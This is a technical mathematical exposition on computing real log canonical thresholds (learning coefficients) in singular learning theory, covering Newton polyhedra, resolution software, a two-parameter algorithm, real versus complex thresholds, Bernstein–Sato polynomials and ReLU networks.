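In the cusp model, K is the square of a function f that takes both signs, and f is often easier to work with. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (Jaudon, 2026) treats the two signs separately. The positive threshold is the exponent of the volume where 0 < f < ε, and the negative threshold is the exponent of the volume where −ε < f < 0.

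Jaudon's theorem assumes that f is nondegenerate and is a Nash function, meaning an analytic function that satisfies a polynomial equation. Suppose also that a pure power of each variable occurs in f. To find the positive threshold, take the compact faces of dimension d − 1 whose face polynomials are positive somewhere off the axes. The plane through each of these faces crosses the diagonal at some distance from the origin, measured by t. Let l⁺ be the reciprocal of the largest such t, and define l⁻ in the same way for negative values. If no face polynomial has a real zero off the axes, the thresholds are l⁺ and l⁻. Otherwise they are

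min(1, l⁺) and min(1, l⁻)

The cap of 1 comes from the zeros of f off the axes. Near the origin, f vanishes to first order at these zeros, so the region |f| < ε around them has volume of order ε. Lin omits this cap when stating the polyhedron rule for nondegenerate functions, so the stated rule gives 2 instead of 1 for a + b. Lin's theorem for ideals is unaffected, because sos-nondegeneracy excludes such zeros.

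The cap is unnecessary when the divergence K is nondegenerate. As Jaudon notes, if a face polynomial of a nondegenerate function has a zero off the axes, the function must change sign, which K cannot do because it is nonnegative. The cap matters when K = f²/2, since then λ = ½ min(1, l⁺, l⁻). In the cone example, l⁺ = l⁻ = 3/2, and the cap gives the correct λ = 1/2.

One of Jaudon's examples is f = a⁹ + b⁴ + a⁴b². Its polygon has two compact edges, on the lines x + 2y = 8 and 2x + 5y = 18, which cross the diagonal at 8/3 and 18/7. The first edge's face polynomial, b⁴ + a⁴b², is never negative, while the second's, a⁹ + a⁴b², takes both signs. The positive threshold is therefore 3/8, and the negative one is 7/18. If f is the mean of a Gaussian model and the true mean is 0, the posterior odds that f is negative tend to zero, but only as n^(−1/144), so halving them takes 2¹⁴⁴ times as much data.

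### Networks, and when to blow up instead

Aoyagi observes that most functions from layered models are degenerate with respect to their Newton polyhedra. The two-unit hyperbolic-tangent network whose true function is zero shows why. Its fibre ideal is generated by a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 and a higher-order multiple of a_2b_2, so the vertices of the polyhedron of K come from (a_1b_1)² and (a_2b_2)². Two product models with separate parameters have the same polyhedron, with λ = 1 and m = 3. But in the network, the face polynomial (a_1b_1 + a_2b_2)² is zero wherever the two units cancel to first order, and λ is only 2/3.

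Two hidden units can cancel in this way whenever they can compute the same function. If their output weights are opposite, their contributions sum to zero even though all their weights are nonzero. When the true function is zero, such parameters exist arbitrarily close to the origin. The zero set of K is then not a union of coordinate subspaces, so K must be degenerate in the original weights.

When there is no cancellation, the polyhedron is a better tool than blow-ups. A poor choice of centres led to an endless series of blow-ups for K = x⁴ + y⁴z², but its polyhedron has vertices (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 2), and the weights 1/4, 1/4 and 0 give λ = 1/2 directly. In general, finding the best weights is a linear programming problem, which remains manageable with many variables and large exponents.

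When a face polynomial does vanish off the axes, one should first try to make the vanishing expression a coordinate. This works if it has a nonzero linear term, like a − b. The expression a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 has none at the origin, so a blow-up has to come first. It need not be followed by a complete resolution. In the two-unit network, one blow-up and the new coordinate c reduced the generators to sc and s³a_2t(t² − 1), with Jacobian s. Near t = 0 the factor t² − 1 is nonzero, so the ideal is generated by monomials and the rule applies, with the Jacobian treated as a prior. The weights must satisfy

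2(β_s + β_c) ≥ 1 and 2(3β_s + β_a + β_t) ≥ 1

and λ is the smallest possible value of 2β_s + β_c + β_a + β_t. The minimum occurs at β_s = 1/6 and β_c = 1/3, with the other weights zero, and equals 2/3. The polyhedron thus replaces the second and third blow-ups, including their side charts. The points t = 1 and t = −1 need the same calculation with t − 1 or t + 1 as the coordinate, and the result is again 2/3.

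## Exact computation by computer

A person using blow-ups or Newton polyhedra by hand must choose the centres or coordinates. Resolution software chooses them by a fixed rule. One such program, a library for the computer algebra system Singular, follows Orlando Villamayor's version of Hironaka's algorithm. Blanco and Frühbis-Krüger (2011), in *Desingularization Algorithms*, describe its output as two lists, one of the final charts and one of all charts. Each chart contains the formulas for the original variables, the equations of the exceptional surfaces and the transformed equation of the variety.

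Frühbis-Krüger (2013), in *Desingularization in Computational Applications and Experiments*, runs the library on f = x⁵ + y² + z². It produces 11 charts, of which 6 are final. With the chart's variables renamed, one of these has

x = u²v, y = u⁵v²w, z = u⁵v²

f = u¹⁰v⁴(v + w² + 1), Jacobian u¹¹v⁴ up to sign

The same surface usually appears in several charts, so a companion library matches the copies by tracing the charts back to their last common ancestor. For each surface, it then returns N, the exponent in f, and ν, which is one more than the exponent in the Jacobian.

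| Surface | N | ν | Ratio ν/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5/4 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 7/5 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 6/5 |
| Original surface f = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The threshold of f is the smallest ratio, 1. Frühbis-Krüger's sample code prints 6/5 because its loop skips the last row. For a Gaussian model with mean f and true mean 0, K = f²/2, so the correct value is λ = 1/2, but the loop's output would give 3/5. Users also have to discard surfaces without real points themselves, because the library does not separate them from the others.

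### What a general resolution costs

Lin wrote in 2010 that no programs for computing real log canonical thresholds existed. Resolution software could in principle compute them, but it becomes too slow as the number of variables grows. It relies on standard bases, which are generating sets that make calculations with an ideal mechanical, and the worst-case complexity of finding one is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Blowing up a centre defined by r equations would add r new variables, so the library immediately splits the result into r charts. This keeps the number of variables down but produces a large tree of charts.

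Finding the centres also takes a lot of computation. The induction on dimension has a separate threshold i for each coefficient c_i. To give all the coefficients the same threshold for a function of order k, the algorithm raises c_i to the power k!/i, so for k = 5 it works with c_2⁶⁰ and c_5²⁴. Brais (2025), in *Streamlining resolution of singularities with weighted blow-ups*, writes that such factorials make even mild singularities infeasible to resolve beyond a fairly low dimension or degree, and gives a construction that avoids them.

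Blanco and Frühbis-Krüger timed the library on a laptop processor. It resolved three surfaces in three-dimensional space in at most a second each, but had not finished resolving the four-variable function x_1x_2²x_3³ − x_4⁶ after two hours. A specialised library for binomials resolved that function in nine seconds and produced 240 charts. One can also find the function's threshold by hand from its Newton polyhedron. The best weights are 1/3 for x_3 and 1/6 for x_4, which sum to a threshold of 1/2.

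The known worst-case bound is far larger than any of these times. *Effective Hironaka resolution and its Complexity* (Bierstone, Grigoriev and colleagues, 2012) bounds the amount of computation in dimension m by a function in the Grzegorczyk class E^(m+3). The index of a class is the number of nested recursions needed to define its functions. E² contains all polynomials, E³ contains towers of exponentials of any fixed height, and E⁴ contains towers whose height grows with the input. Blanco and Frühbis-Krüger joke that a computer scientist would read the bound as "completely hopeless", but it is only an upper bound, and they point out that practical examples are often far from the worst case.

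Different processors can work on separate charts at the same time, although this does not make the tree of charts smaller. *Embedded desingularization for arithmetic surfaces* (2017) rewrites the procedure as a Petri net, a diagram of tasks in which each task starts as soon as its inputs are ready. *Massively Parallel Modular Methods in Commutative Algebra and Algebraic Geometry* (2024) lists resolution of singularities among the applications of a parallel version of Singular.

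Weighted blow-ups make the computation smaller. *Algorithmic resolution via weighted blowings up* (Lee, 2020) compares a Singular implementation of the weighted method with Villamayor's algorithm on 18 examples. For x² + y³ + z⁵, the weighted method needs one blow-up and produces three final charts, while Villamayor's algorithm needs 61 blow-ups and produces 65. However, Lee's program stops when the variety is smooth, and computing λ requires normal crossing form. In another of Lee's examples, x⁵ + x³y³ + y⁸, substituting x = vu³ and y = u² gives u¹⁵(v⁵ + v³ + u). The curve v⁵ + v³ + u = 0 is smooth but tangent to u = 0, so reaching normal crossing form takes further blow-ups.

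### An algorithm for two parameters

With two parameters, there are always coordinates in which the Newton polygon gives λ, so a program can search for those coordinates instead of computing a resolution. In August 2026, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues published the first algorithm that does this exactly for every polynomial. It takes a polynomial f(x, y) with rational coefficients that is equivalent to K near the origin, where x and y now denote the parameters. The degrees of f in x and y are d_x and d_y.

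1. Set an allowance B = (d_y + 1/2)d_x.
2. Compute the Newton polygon and the distance δ at which the diagonal enters it. If the diagonal enters at a vertex or on an unbounded edge, return 1/δ.
3. Otherwise, the diagonal crosses a compact edge. Apart from powers of x and y, its face polynomial is a product of factors y^q − c·x^p. If p and q are both greater than 1, return 1/δ.
4. If q = 1, find the factor y − b·x^p that occurs most often, and let μ be its multiplicity. If μ ≤ δ, the polygon is normalized, and the answer is 1/δ.
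5. If μ > δ, replace y with y + b·x^p, which turns the repeated factor into y. Reduce B by the amount by which p has grown since the last shift. If B is still positive, go back to step 2.
6. Once B is used up, test the polygon one last time. Return 1/δ if it is normalized and 1/μ if it is not.

The number b is rational. If it were irrational, its algebraic conjugates would give other factors with the same multiplicity. This is impossible because μ > δ, so the factor given by b accounts for more than half the degree of the face polynomial, and no other factor can occur as often.

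A reimplementation of the algorithm needs to check which variable to shift. If the repeated factor is x − c·y^q with q > 1, it has to exchange x and y before starting, because the published pseudocode assumes that this has been done. Applied directly to (x − y²)², the pseudocode returns 3/4 instead of 1/2.

### Why the older procedure can run for ever

Without the allowance, the steps above amount to Varchenko's older procedure, which does not always stop. Take a Gaussian model with mean (1 − x)y − x and true mean 0. The true parameters near the origin form the smooth curve

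y = x/(1 − x) = x + x² + x³ + ...

and λ = 1/2. The first shift replaces y with y + x and changes the mean to (1 − x)y − x². The next shift gives (1 − x)y − x³, and so on. The successive values of 1/δ are 1, 3/4, 2/3, 5/8, ..., which approach 1/2 but never reach it. In the new algorithm, K has degree 2 in each variable, so B = 5. After five shifts the polygon is still not normalized, and the algorithm returns 1/μ = 1/2.

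*Reading the log canonical threshold of a plane curve singularity* (Paemurru, 2024) analyses the older procedure for the complex threshold. The procedure gives the exact value if the singularity is isolated. Otherwise, it may give only approximations, though these can be arbitrarily close, because cutting off a power series after degree D changes the threshold by at most 2/(D + 1). Divergences usually fall into the second case, since K vanishes to at least second order along any curve of true parameters. Paemurru notes that no algorithm can find the exact threshold for every power series, because none can decide whether a power series is zero. For polynomials, Paemurru suggests that a bound in terms of the degree would solve the problem.

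Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues obtain their bound from the roots of f. Solving f = 0 for y gives d_y solutions, which are power series in x, possibly with fractional exponents. The shifts reproduce, one by one, the initial terms that μ of these solutions share. Two different solutions can share only a limited number of terms, because the discriminant of f, after repeated factors are removed, is a nonzero polynomial in x of degree at most (2d_y − 1)d_x. This discriminant is the product of the squared differences between solutions, times a power of the leading coefficient, so no difference can vanish to too high an order at x = 0. The resulting limit is (d_y + 1/2)d_x. Solutions that agree beyond this limit are identical, so f then contains a factor repeated μ times, and the exponent along that factor's curve is 1/μ.

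The algorithm needs on the order of d_x²d_y⁴ arithmetic operations, up to logarithmic factors. It is not known whether the bound on the number of steps can be improved.

### Exact and sampled values for a small network

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks with two inputs, two outputs and the activation function x^r. All L layers use the same weight matrix W, with rows (θ_1 + θ_2, θ_1²) and (θ_1², θ_2²), so the model has only two parameters at any depth. The true function is zero, and the coefficients are local values at θ_1 = θ_2 = 0.

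At depth 1, K is equivalent to the sum of the squared entries of W:

H = (θ_1 + θ_2)² + 2θ_1⁴ + θ_2⁴

The first polygon has δ = 1 and a double factor θ_1 + θ_2, so the algorithm replaces θ_2 with θ_2 − θ_1. The terms on the new edge are θ_2² + 3θ_1⁴, which gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

They also ran a sampling estimator, which infers λ from the average loss at parameters drawn near the origin. The percentages in the table show how far each estimate is below the exact value, and dashes mark cases without a result.

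| Depth L | Exact, r = 2 | Sampled, r = 2 | Exact, r = 3 | Sampled, r = 3 | Exact, r = 4 | Sampled, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.677 (9.7%) | 3/4 | 0.677 (9.7%) | 3/4 | 0.677 (9.7%) |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.154 (38.4%) | 3/16 | 0.081 (56.8%) | 3/20 | 0.093 (38.0%) |
| 3 | 3/28 | 0.038 (64.5%) | 3/52 | 0.025 (56.7%) | 1/28 | 0.019 (46.8%) |
| 4 | 1/20 | 0.014 (72.0%) | 3/160 | 0.007 (62.7%) | – | – |
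| 5 | 3/124 | 0.006 (75.2%) | – | – | – | – |

All the exact values fit the formula

λ = 3(r − 1)/(4(r^L − 1))

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues report this as a pattern, but a short argument proves it for every depth. The output is homogeneous in the entries of W, of degree M = 1 + r + ... + r^(L−1). Near the origin, W is approximately a multiple of a matrix with rows (v, 1) and (1, 1), or of the matrix whose only nonzero entry is in the top left corner. None of these matrices makes the network compute the zero function, so K is equivalent to H^M. Raising a function to the power M divides λ by M, so λ is (3/4)/M. The coefficient falls with depth because repeating the matrix adds no parameters but makes the output vanish to a higher order.

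The same argument shows that one shift is enough in every case, so the experiment does not test the stopping rule. The difficulty is the size of the polynomial, which has degree 4M. For r = 2 and L = 5 the degree is 124, and expanding the polynomial took 154 of the 220 seconds. For r = 3 and L = 4 the degree is 160, and the whole calculation took almost 20 minutes. The three cases of degree 340 or more did not finish within an hour. The sampler took seven to ten minutes per case, on different hardware.

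The sampling errors are for only one choice of hyperparameters, and a tuned sampler might do better. A likely cause is that the chains were too short. For r = 2 and L = 5, the region where K < 1/n reaches values of θ_1 of order n^(−1/124), which is 0.95 at n = 1,000. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, the sampler's noise typically moves a parameter by only about 0.3 in 10,000 steps, so the chains stay where K is almost zero and the estimate is too low.

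### From one point to the whole parameter set

The algorithm gives λ at one point, but the free energy depends on the minimum λ over all true parameters. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe how to find this minimum for a polynomial H equivalent to K on the whole parameter set. They first write H as a constant times H_1 · H_2² · H_3³ ···, where the H_k have no repeated or common factors. At a smooth point of the curve H_k = 0 that lies on no other curve, the local coefficient is 1/k. This leaves only the finitely many points where the curves cross or have singularities. They move each of these points to the origin and run the algorithm there. The global λ is the smallest value found, counting only real points in the parameter set.

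If one of these points has irrational coordinates, moving it to the origin produces irrational coefficients, which the algorithm does not yet handle. At a boundary point, the algorithm gives only a lower bound on the local learning coefficient.

One can read the polynomial H directly from a network with power activations, but must derive it first for other networks. In a larger model, one can freeze all but two weights and use the exact coefficient of the remaining two-parameter model to check a sampler.

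For more than two parameters, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no algorithm for computing λ that avoids resolution. Programs can find the complex threshold from the largest root of the Bernstein–Sato polynomial b. The number −λ is also a root of b, but there is no known way to tell which root it is.

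## Real and complex thresholds are different numbers

The parameters of a statistical model are real, but programs that compute Bernstein–Sato polynomials treat them as complex. Most theorems about thresholds do too, because algebraic geometers, as Aoyagi notes, usually work over an algebraically closed field, in which every non-constant polynomial has a root. The complex threshold is never larger than the real one, but it can be much smaller, even for a regular model with three parameters.

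### Two definitions

Let f be a real analytic function that vanishes at w_0. Its power series also converges for complex w near w_0, so f extends to a neighbourhood in C^d. The two thresholds at w_0 are:

- the real threshold, the supremum of the c for which |f|^(−c) has a finite integral over a small real neighbourhood of w_0
- the complex threshold, the supremum of the c for which |f|^(−2c) has a finite integral over a small complex neighbourhood of w_0

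The 2 in the complex exponent compensates for the doubled dimension. If f = w, the real integral of |w|^(−c) converges for c < 1. In polar coordinates, the complex integral of |w|^(−2c) becomes an integral of r^(−2c)·r, which also converges for c < 1. Grulha states that leaving out the 2 halves the complex threshold, but for f = w, leaving it out doubles the threshold.

The real threshold of the divergence K is λ. For a Gaussian model with mean f and true mean 0, λ is half the real threshold of f.

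Both thresholds can be computed from one resolution. Blow-ups defined by real equations also resolve f over the complex numbers if we continue until the complex zero set has normal crossings. Each of the resulting surfaces, called divisors, has a ratio (h + 1)/N, where N is its exponent in f and h is its exponent in the Jacobian. The complex threshold is the smallest ratio among all divisors that contain a point over w_0. The real threshold, as Jaudon explains, is the smallest ratio among divisors that contain a real point over w_0.

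The real minimum runs over fewer divisors, so the real threshold is at least as large as the complex one. The two thresholds are equal exactly when a divisor that attains the complex minimum has a real point over w_0. Mustață (2014), in *The dimension of jet schemes of singular varieties*, defines the complex threshold as an infimum over the divisors of all blow-ups, but a single resolution is enough to find it.

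Software may also report a global threshold, which takes into account complex zeros far from any real parameter. Jaudon's example is x² + y² + 1, which has no real zeros but has a global complex threshold of 1.

### The sum of three squares

Up to a constant factor, a regular model with three parameters has K = x² + y² + z² in suitable coordinates, and λ = d/2 = 3/2. Blow up the origin with x = s, y = st and z = su:

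K = s²(1 + t² + u²), Jacobian s²

The ratio for s is (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2. For real t and u, the bracket is at least 1, so it adds no further ratio and the real threshold is 3/2. For complex t and u, the bracket vanishes along a smooth surface, which contains the point t = i, u = 0. This surface has exponent 1 in K and 0 in the Jacobian, so its ratio is (0 + 1)/1 = 1. The complex threshold is the smaller of the two ratios, which is 1.

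The extra divisor comes from the zero set of K. Over the complex numbers, x² + y² + z² = 0 is a cone of dimension 2, which contains all multiples of (1, i, 0). Its only real point is the origin. At every other point of the cone, K vanishes to first order, so |K|^(−2c) is not integrable there for c ≥ 1. The real integral excludes these points and reduces to the integral of r^(−2c)·r², which converges for c < 3/2.

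For a sum of d squares, the real threshold λ is d/2, but the complex threshold is 1 for every d ≥ 2. In a regular model with 100 parameters and n = 1,000, the penalty λ log n is 345, while using the complex threshold in place of λ would give 6.9.

For the sum of two squares, x² + y², the real and complex thresholds agree, but the multiplicities differ. The polynomial factors as (x + iy)(x − iy), so its complex zero set is two lines that cross at the origin. Jaudon finds a complex pole of order 2 and a real pole of order 1. Using the complex order would wrongly subtract log log n, or 1.9 at n = 1,000, from the penalty of a regular two-parameter model.

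The signs in a sum of squares also don't affect its complex threshold. Substituting x = ix′ turns x² + y² + z² into −x′² + y² + z², so the two functions have the same complex threshold. But the second function vanishes on a real cone, and its real threshold is 1.

### What the Bernstein–Sato polynomial gives

The Bernstein–Sato polynomial of f is the b of lowest degree, with leading coefficient 1, in Bernstein's identity b(s) f^s = P f^(s+1), where P is a differential operator. For the sum of three squares, P is a quarter of the Laplacian, the sum of the three second derivatives:

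(∂²/∂x² + ∂²/∂y² + ∂²/∂z²) K^(s+1) = 4(s + 1)(s + 3/2) K^s

So b(s) = (s + 1)(s + 3/2), with roots −1 and −3/2. By a theorem in Kollár's *Singularities of Pairs* (1997), the largest root is minus the complex threshold. The complex threshold is therefore 1, while the real threshold, λ = 3/2, is minus the other root.

If f vanishes somewhere, then −1 is a root of b. Putting s = −1 in the identity gives b(−1)/f = P·1. The right side is analytic and 1/f is not, so b(−1) = 0. The largest root is therefore at least −1, so it cannot give a λ above 1.

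The online notes *Bernstein–Sato Polynomials and Zeta Functions of Singularities* nevertheless make this mistake. They give the correct polynomial for a sum of squares and observe that its largest root is always −1. They then state that λ is minus the largest root, and credit this to Morihiko Saito's 2007 paper, which contains counterexamples. The abstract of Watanabe's *Algebraic analysis for neural network learning* (1999) can be misread the same way, because it states that a zero of the polynomial and its multiplicity determine λ and m, without specifying which zero.

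Removing one factor s + 1 from the Bernstein-Sato polynomial and taking the largest remaining root does not always give the real threshold λ. Lee (2026), in *Estimates for roots of Bernstein-Sato polynomials via log resolutions by orbifolds*, writes the complex threshold as min(1, α̃), where −α̃ is that root. For K = x² + y² + z², α̃ = 3/2, which equals λ. For K = (x² + y² + z²)², applying the Laplacian twice gives the roots −1/2, −3/4, −1 and −5/4, so α̃ = 1/2, while λ = 3/4 comes from the second-largest root.

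In his 1999 conference paper, Watanabe avoids the mistake, because he uses the polynomial only to continue the zeta function and locate its possible poles, and finds λ by resolution. For three squares, suppose that the prior φ is smooth and vanishes near the boundary. Integrating by parts gives

ζ(z) = 1/(4(z + 1)(z + 3/2)) · ∫ K^(z+1) Δφ dw

where Δ is the Laplacian. The integral converges for Re(z) > −5/2, so the only possible poles in that region are the two roots of b. At z = −1 the integral is that of Δφ alone, which is zero, so there is no pole. At z = −3/2 it is the integral of Δφ/r, which equals −4πφ(0). That pole is present whenever φ(0) > 0, and it gives λ = 3/2.

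### Saito's results

Saito wrote *On Real Log Canonical Thresholds* to answer questions from Watanabe. It proves that minus the real threshold is always a root of b, and that the order of the pole there is at most the multiplicity of the root. The order can be lower. For x² + y², b(s) = (s + 1)², so the root −1 has multiplicity 2, but the pole there has order m = 1.

Saito states a wider result about real jumping numbers, the values of α at which the set of analytic functions g with |g|/|f|^α integrable becomes smaller. The result is that every jumping number less than the real threshold plus 1 is the negative of a root of b. This fails for the sum of three squares, whose jumping numbers are 3/2, 2, 5/2 and so on, because −2 is not a root of b. The proof does not account for positive and negative values of g cancelling in the integral. The threshold itself involves only g = 1, where nothing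 cancels, so the result needed for λ is unaffected.

Saito calls f ordinary if its real zero set has codimension 1, and exceptional otherwise. Only exceptional functions can have a real threshold above 1. If a divergence vanishes on a hypersurface, it vanishes there to order at least 2, so λ ≤ 1/2. Every model with λ > 1/2 is therefore exceptional, including the two-unit hyperbolic-tangent network with true function zero, where λ = 2/3. The real and complex thresholds can differ even when f is ordinary. For example, x(x² + y² + z²)² is ordinary, but at the origin its real threshold is 3/5 and its complex threshold is 1/2.

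If the lowest-order part of K has degree k and no real zero except the origin, one blow-up completes the real resolution, and Saito obtains λ = d/k. All three functions below have d = 3 and k = 4. The function F is a homogeneous polynomial of degree 6 in general position.

| K | λ | Complex threshold |
|---|---|---|
| (x² + y² + z²)² | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| (x² + y² + z²)² + F | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ | 3/4 | 3/4 |

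In the second row, the first blow-up gives s⁴(p² + s²F(1, t, u)) with p = 1 + t² + u² and Jacobian s². Over the complex numbers p can vanish, so we need another blow-up at s = p = 0. Substituting p = sp_1 gives the factor s⁶ and the Jacobian s³, so the ratio is 4/6. This divisor lies over the origin but has no real points.

Near the origin in real space, each of these functions is within constant factors of r⁴, so they are equivalent and have the same λ. But their complex thresholds differ, so replacing K with an equivalent polynomial can change the complex threshold. Each complex threshold is still a lower bound for λ, and the largest gives the tightest bound.

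With two parameters, the real and complex thresholds at a real point are always equal. In coordinates where the Newton polygon gives the real threshold, it also gives the complex one. Only a factor of a face polynomial with multiplicity above the Newton distance δ could prevent this, and a non-real factor cannot have multiplicity that high because its complex conjugate has the same multiplicity. Algorithms for the complex thresholds of plane curves therefore also give λ for two-parameter models, though not always m.

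### Properties that fail over the reals

The complex threshold is lower semicontinuous. If functions f_a converge to f_0 as a tends to 0, their thresholds at a fixed point cannot stay below that of f_0 by a fixed amount. The real threshold can behave differently, as a family from Jaudon's paper shows:

f_a = x² + y² + z² + az

At a = 0, the real threshold at the origin is 3/2. For every other a, the gradient at the origin is nonzero, so the threshold is 1. In a Gaussian model with mean f_a and true mean 0, the true parameters form a sphere of diameter |a| when a ≠ 0, and λ = 1/2. At a = 0, the sphere shrinks to a point and λ jumps to 3/4.

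Jaudon illustrates the failure with a different family, x² + y² + az², whose real threshold is 3/2 for a > 0 and 1 for a ≤ 0. These values are lower semicontinuous in the usual sense, because the value at a = 0 is the lower one, but they violate a stronger, algebraic version of the property. Over the complex numbers, the values of a for which the threshold is at most a given number are the solutions of polynomial equations. Here the real threshold is at most 1 exactly on the half-line a ≤ 0, which is not the solution set of any polynomial equations.

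Inversion of adjunction concerns restriction to a smooth hypersurface, for example by fixing one parameter. Over the complex numbers this can never raise the threshold. Jaudon's real counterexample is

f = x² + y² + z² + v³

which has real threshold 1 at the origin, because its zero set contains smooth real points arbitrarily close by. Fixing v = 0 leaves three squares, with threshold 3/2. In the Gaussian model with mean f and true mean 0, fixing a parameter at its true value therefore raises λ from 1/2 to 3/4.

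Freezing some of a model's parameters can give a model with a larger λ than the full model. The complex threshold of the restricted divergence is still a lower bound for the full model's λ, because it is at most the complex threshold of K, which is at most λ. If all but two parameters are frozen, the real and complex thresholds of the restricted function agree. The exact algorithm for two parameters therefore gives a lower bound on the local λ of a larger model, provided that the restricted divergence is not identically zero.

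### Counting truncated curves

Jets describe both thresholds without mentioning a resolution. A j-jet is a curve

v(t) = v_0 + v_1t + ... + v_jt^j

with all higher powers of t discarded. It has (j + 1)d coefficients. Consider the jets for which f(v(t)) has no term up to t^j, so that the curve touches the zero set to that order, and let D_j be the dimension of the set they form. Mustață proved in an earlier paper, *Singularities of Pairs via Jet Schemes*, that the complex threshold is the smallest value of

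d − D_j/(j + 1), j = 0, 1, 2, ...

Jaudon proves the same formula for the real threshold, with D_j replaced by the dimension of the set of real jets. The formula resembles the definition of λ by volume, with t^(j+1) in place of ε and the number of independent conditions on the jet in place of the exponent.

For three squares and j = 1, the conditions are v_0·v_0 = 0 and v_0·v_1 = 0. Over the reals, v_0 must be zero and v_1 is free, so D_1 = 3 and the formula gives 3 − 3/2 = 3/2. Over the complex numbers, v_0 can be any point of the two-dimensional cone v_0·v_0 = 0. For each nonzero v_0, v_1 can be any point of a plane, so D_1 = 4 and the formula gives 3 − 4/2 = 1.

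The real values for j = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 3/2, 2 and 3/2. The minimum recurs whenever j + 1 is a multiple of N, the exponent in f of a divisor that attains the real threshold. (Jaudon's statement has j in place of j + 1, but here j = 2 gives 2.)

Each real jet calculation gives an upper bound on the threshold. The equations are easy to write down by repeatedly differentiating f as if its variables were functions of t, as Mustață does. It is harder to know at which order j to stop. For the cusp b² − a³, the bounds for j = 0 to 4 are all 1, and the correct value of 5/6 first appears at j = 5, when a starts at t² and b at t³. The calculation then has 12 unknown coefficients. The method is meant to avoid finding a resolution, but the order that is sufficient depends on one.

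Standard algebra software also computes the complex dimension of the solution set. This can exceed the real dimension, so the resulting number need not bound λ in either direction. According to Mustață's survey, jet spaces are known explicitly for very few singular examples. Jets have been more useful in proofs than in computation. Mustață derives semicontinuity of the complex threshold from the fact that the dimension of the relevant jet sets cannot drop in the limit. The dimension of real solution sets can drop, as it does when a sphere shrinks to a point.

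### Using a complex result safely

The complex threshold of K at a true parameter is a lower bound for the local λ there. The bound also holds on the boundary of the parameter set and for any prior that stays finite. The smallest complex threshold over the real true parameters is a lower bound for the global λ.

If K is equivalent to a sum of squares, the fibre ideal gives a bound that is at least as good. *Bernstein-Sato polynomials of arbitrary varieties*, by Budur, Mustață and Saito, defines a Bernstein–Sato polynomial for ideals, whose largest root is again minus the complex threshold. In its convention, the ideal generated by x, y and z has threshold 3, and half of this is the correct λ = 3/2. The ideal avoids the earlier problem because its complex zeros are only the points where x, y and z all vanish, whereas x² + y² + z² also vanishes at complex points where the squares cancel. The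 ideal does not always help. For a Gaussian model with mean x² + y² + z², it has a single generator and gives 1/2, but the correct value is 3/4.

To prove equality, we need one divisor that has real points over a true parameter and whose ratio equals the complex threshold. If the prior is positive there, this divisor gives a matching upper bound on λ, so the real resolution need not be completed. For example, let the mean of a Gaussian model be the determinant of a k × k matrix W of parameters, with true mean 0. An identity due to Arthur Cayley gives

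det(∂/∂w_ij) (det W)^(s+1) = (s + 1)(s + 2) ··· (s + k) (det W)^s

The largest root is −1, so the complex threshold of the determinant is 1, and λ ≥ 1/2. At real matrices of rank k − 1, the determinant vanishes to first order, so the real zero set has ratio 1 and λ ≤ 1/2. So λ = 1/2, and m = 1 because −1 is a simple root. In general, if no divisor that attains the complex minimum has a real point over a true parameter, λ is strictly larger than the complex threshold and must be calculated over the real numbers.

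## ReLU networks and other models that are not analytic

Every calculation of λ so far, real or complex, began with a convergent power series for K. For most modern neural networks, K does not have one at every parameter, because the networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) or a similar function. The ReLU, max(0, t), has a kink at t = 0. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) points out that, strictly speaking, it is wrong to talk about the real log canonical threshold of a ReLU network. The volume V(ε) still exists, but it need not follow a power law with a positive exponent.

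### Two ways to lose λ

One failure has already appeared. K = exp(−1/w²) is smooth but not analytic at 0, and its free energy has no log n term. With a uniform prior on [−1, 1], V(ε) = (log(1/ε))^(−1/2), so the free energy grows like ½ log log n. At n = 1,000 this is 0.97, compared with 3.45 for a regular model with one parameter. The zeta function is

ζ(z) = e^(−z) − √(πz) · erfc(√z)

where erfc is the complementary error function. Near z = 0 it behaves like 1 − √(πz). It therefore has a branch point at 0 and no meromorphic continuation to the whole plane, so there is no largest pole from which to read λ.

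A ReLU can cause a different failure. Let the regression function be a·max(0, x − b), with x uniform on [0, 1], Gaussian noise of variance 1 and a true function of zero. Then

K = a²(1 − b)³/6 for 0 ≤ b ≤ 1, and K = 0 for b ≥ 1

If b is at least 1, the unit outputs zero for every input, and we call it dead. Suppose that a is uniform on [−1, 1] and b on [0, 2]. Half of the prior probability then belongs to dead units, and for ε up to 1/6

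V(ε) = 1/2 + (3/2)(6ε)^(1/3) − (6ε)^(1/2)

This tends to 1/2 as ε shrinks, so λ = 0, and F_n − nS_n tends to log 2. An analytic K on a connected domain cannot behave like this unless it is zero everywhere, because if it vanishes on an open set, its power series there is zero, and K is then zero on the whole domain. Murfet and Troiani assume that their function is not identically zero on any connected component. For analytic functions, this assumption rules out open sets of zeros, but this K satisfies it and still vanishes on an open set.

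Restricting b to values below 1 removes the dead units. The zeta function becomes

ζ(z) = 6^(−z) / ((2z + 1)(3z + 1))

so λ = 1/3 and m = 1. The zeta function for the full range of b is half of this, because K^z is zero on the dead region when z has a positive real part. Its largest pole is still −1/3, and anyone who reads λ from it will get the wrong answer. The warning sign is that ζ(z) tends to 1/2 as z approaches 0 from the right, when it should tend to 1. If we leave out the noise in the data, the posterior probability that the unit is alive is about 0.26 at n = 1,000, and it falls like n^(−1/3).

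### The network, the divergence and the likelihood ratio

K averages over inputs, so it can be analytic even when the network's output is not analytic in the weights. The proof for random data also needs the log likelihood ratio f to equal √K, up to sign, times a factor that is well behaved near the zero set of K. This factorization can fail even when K is a polynomial.

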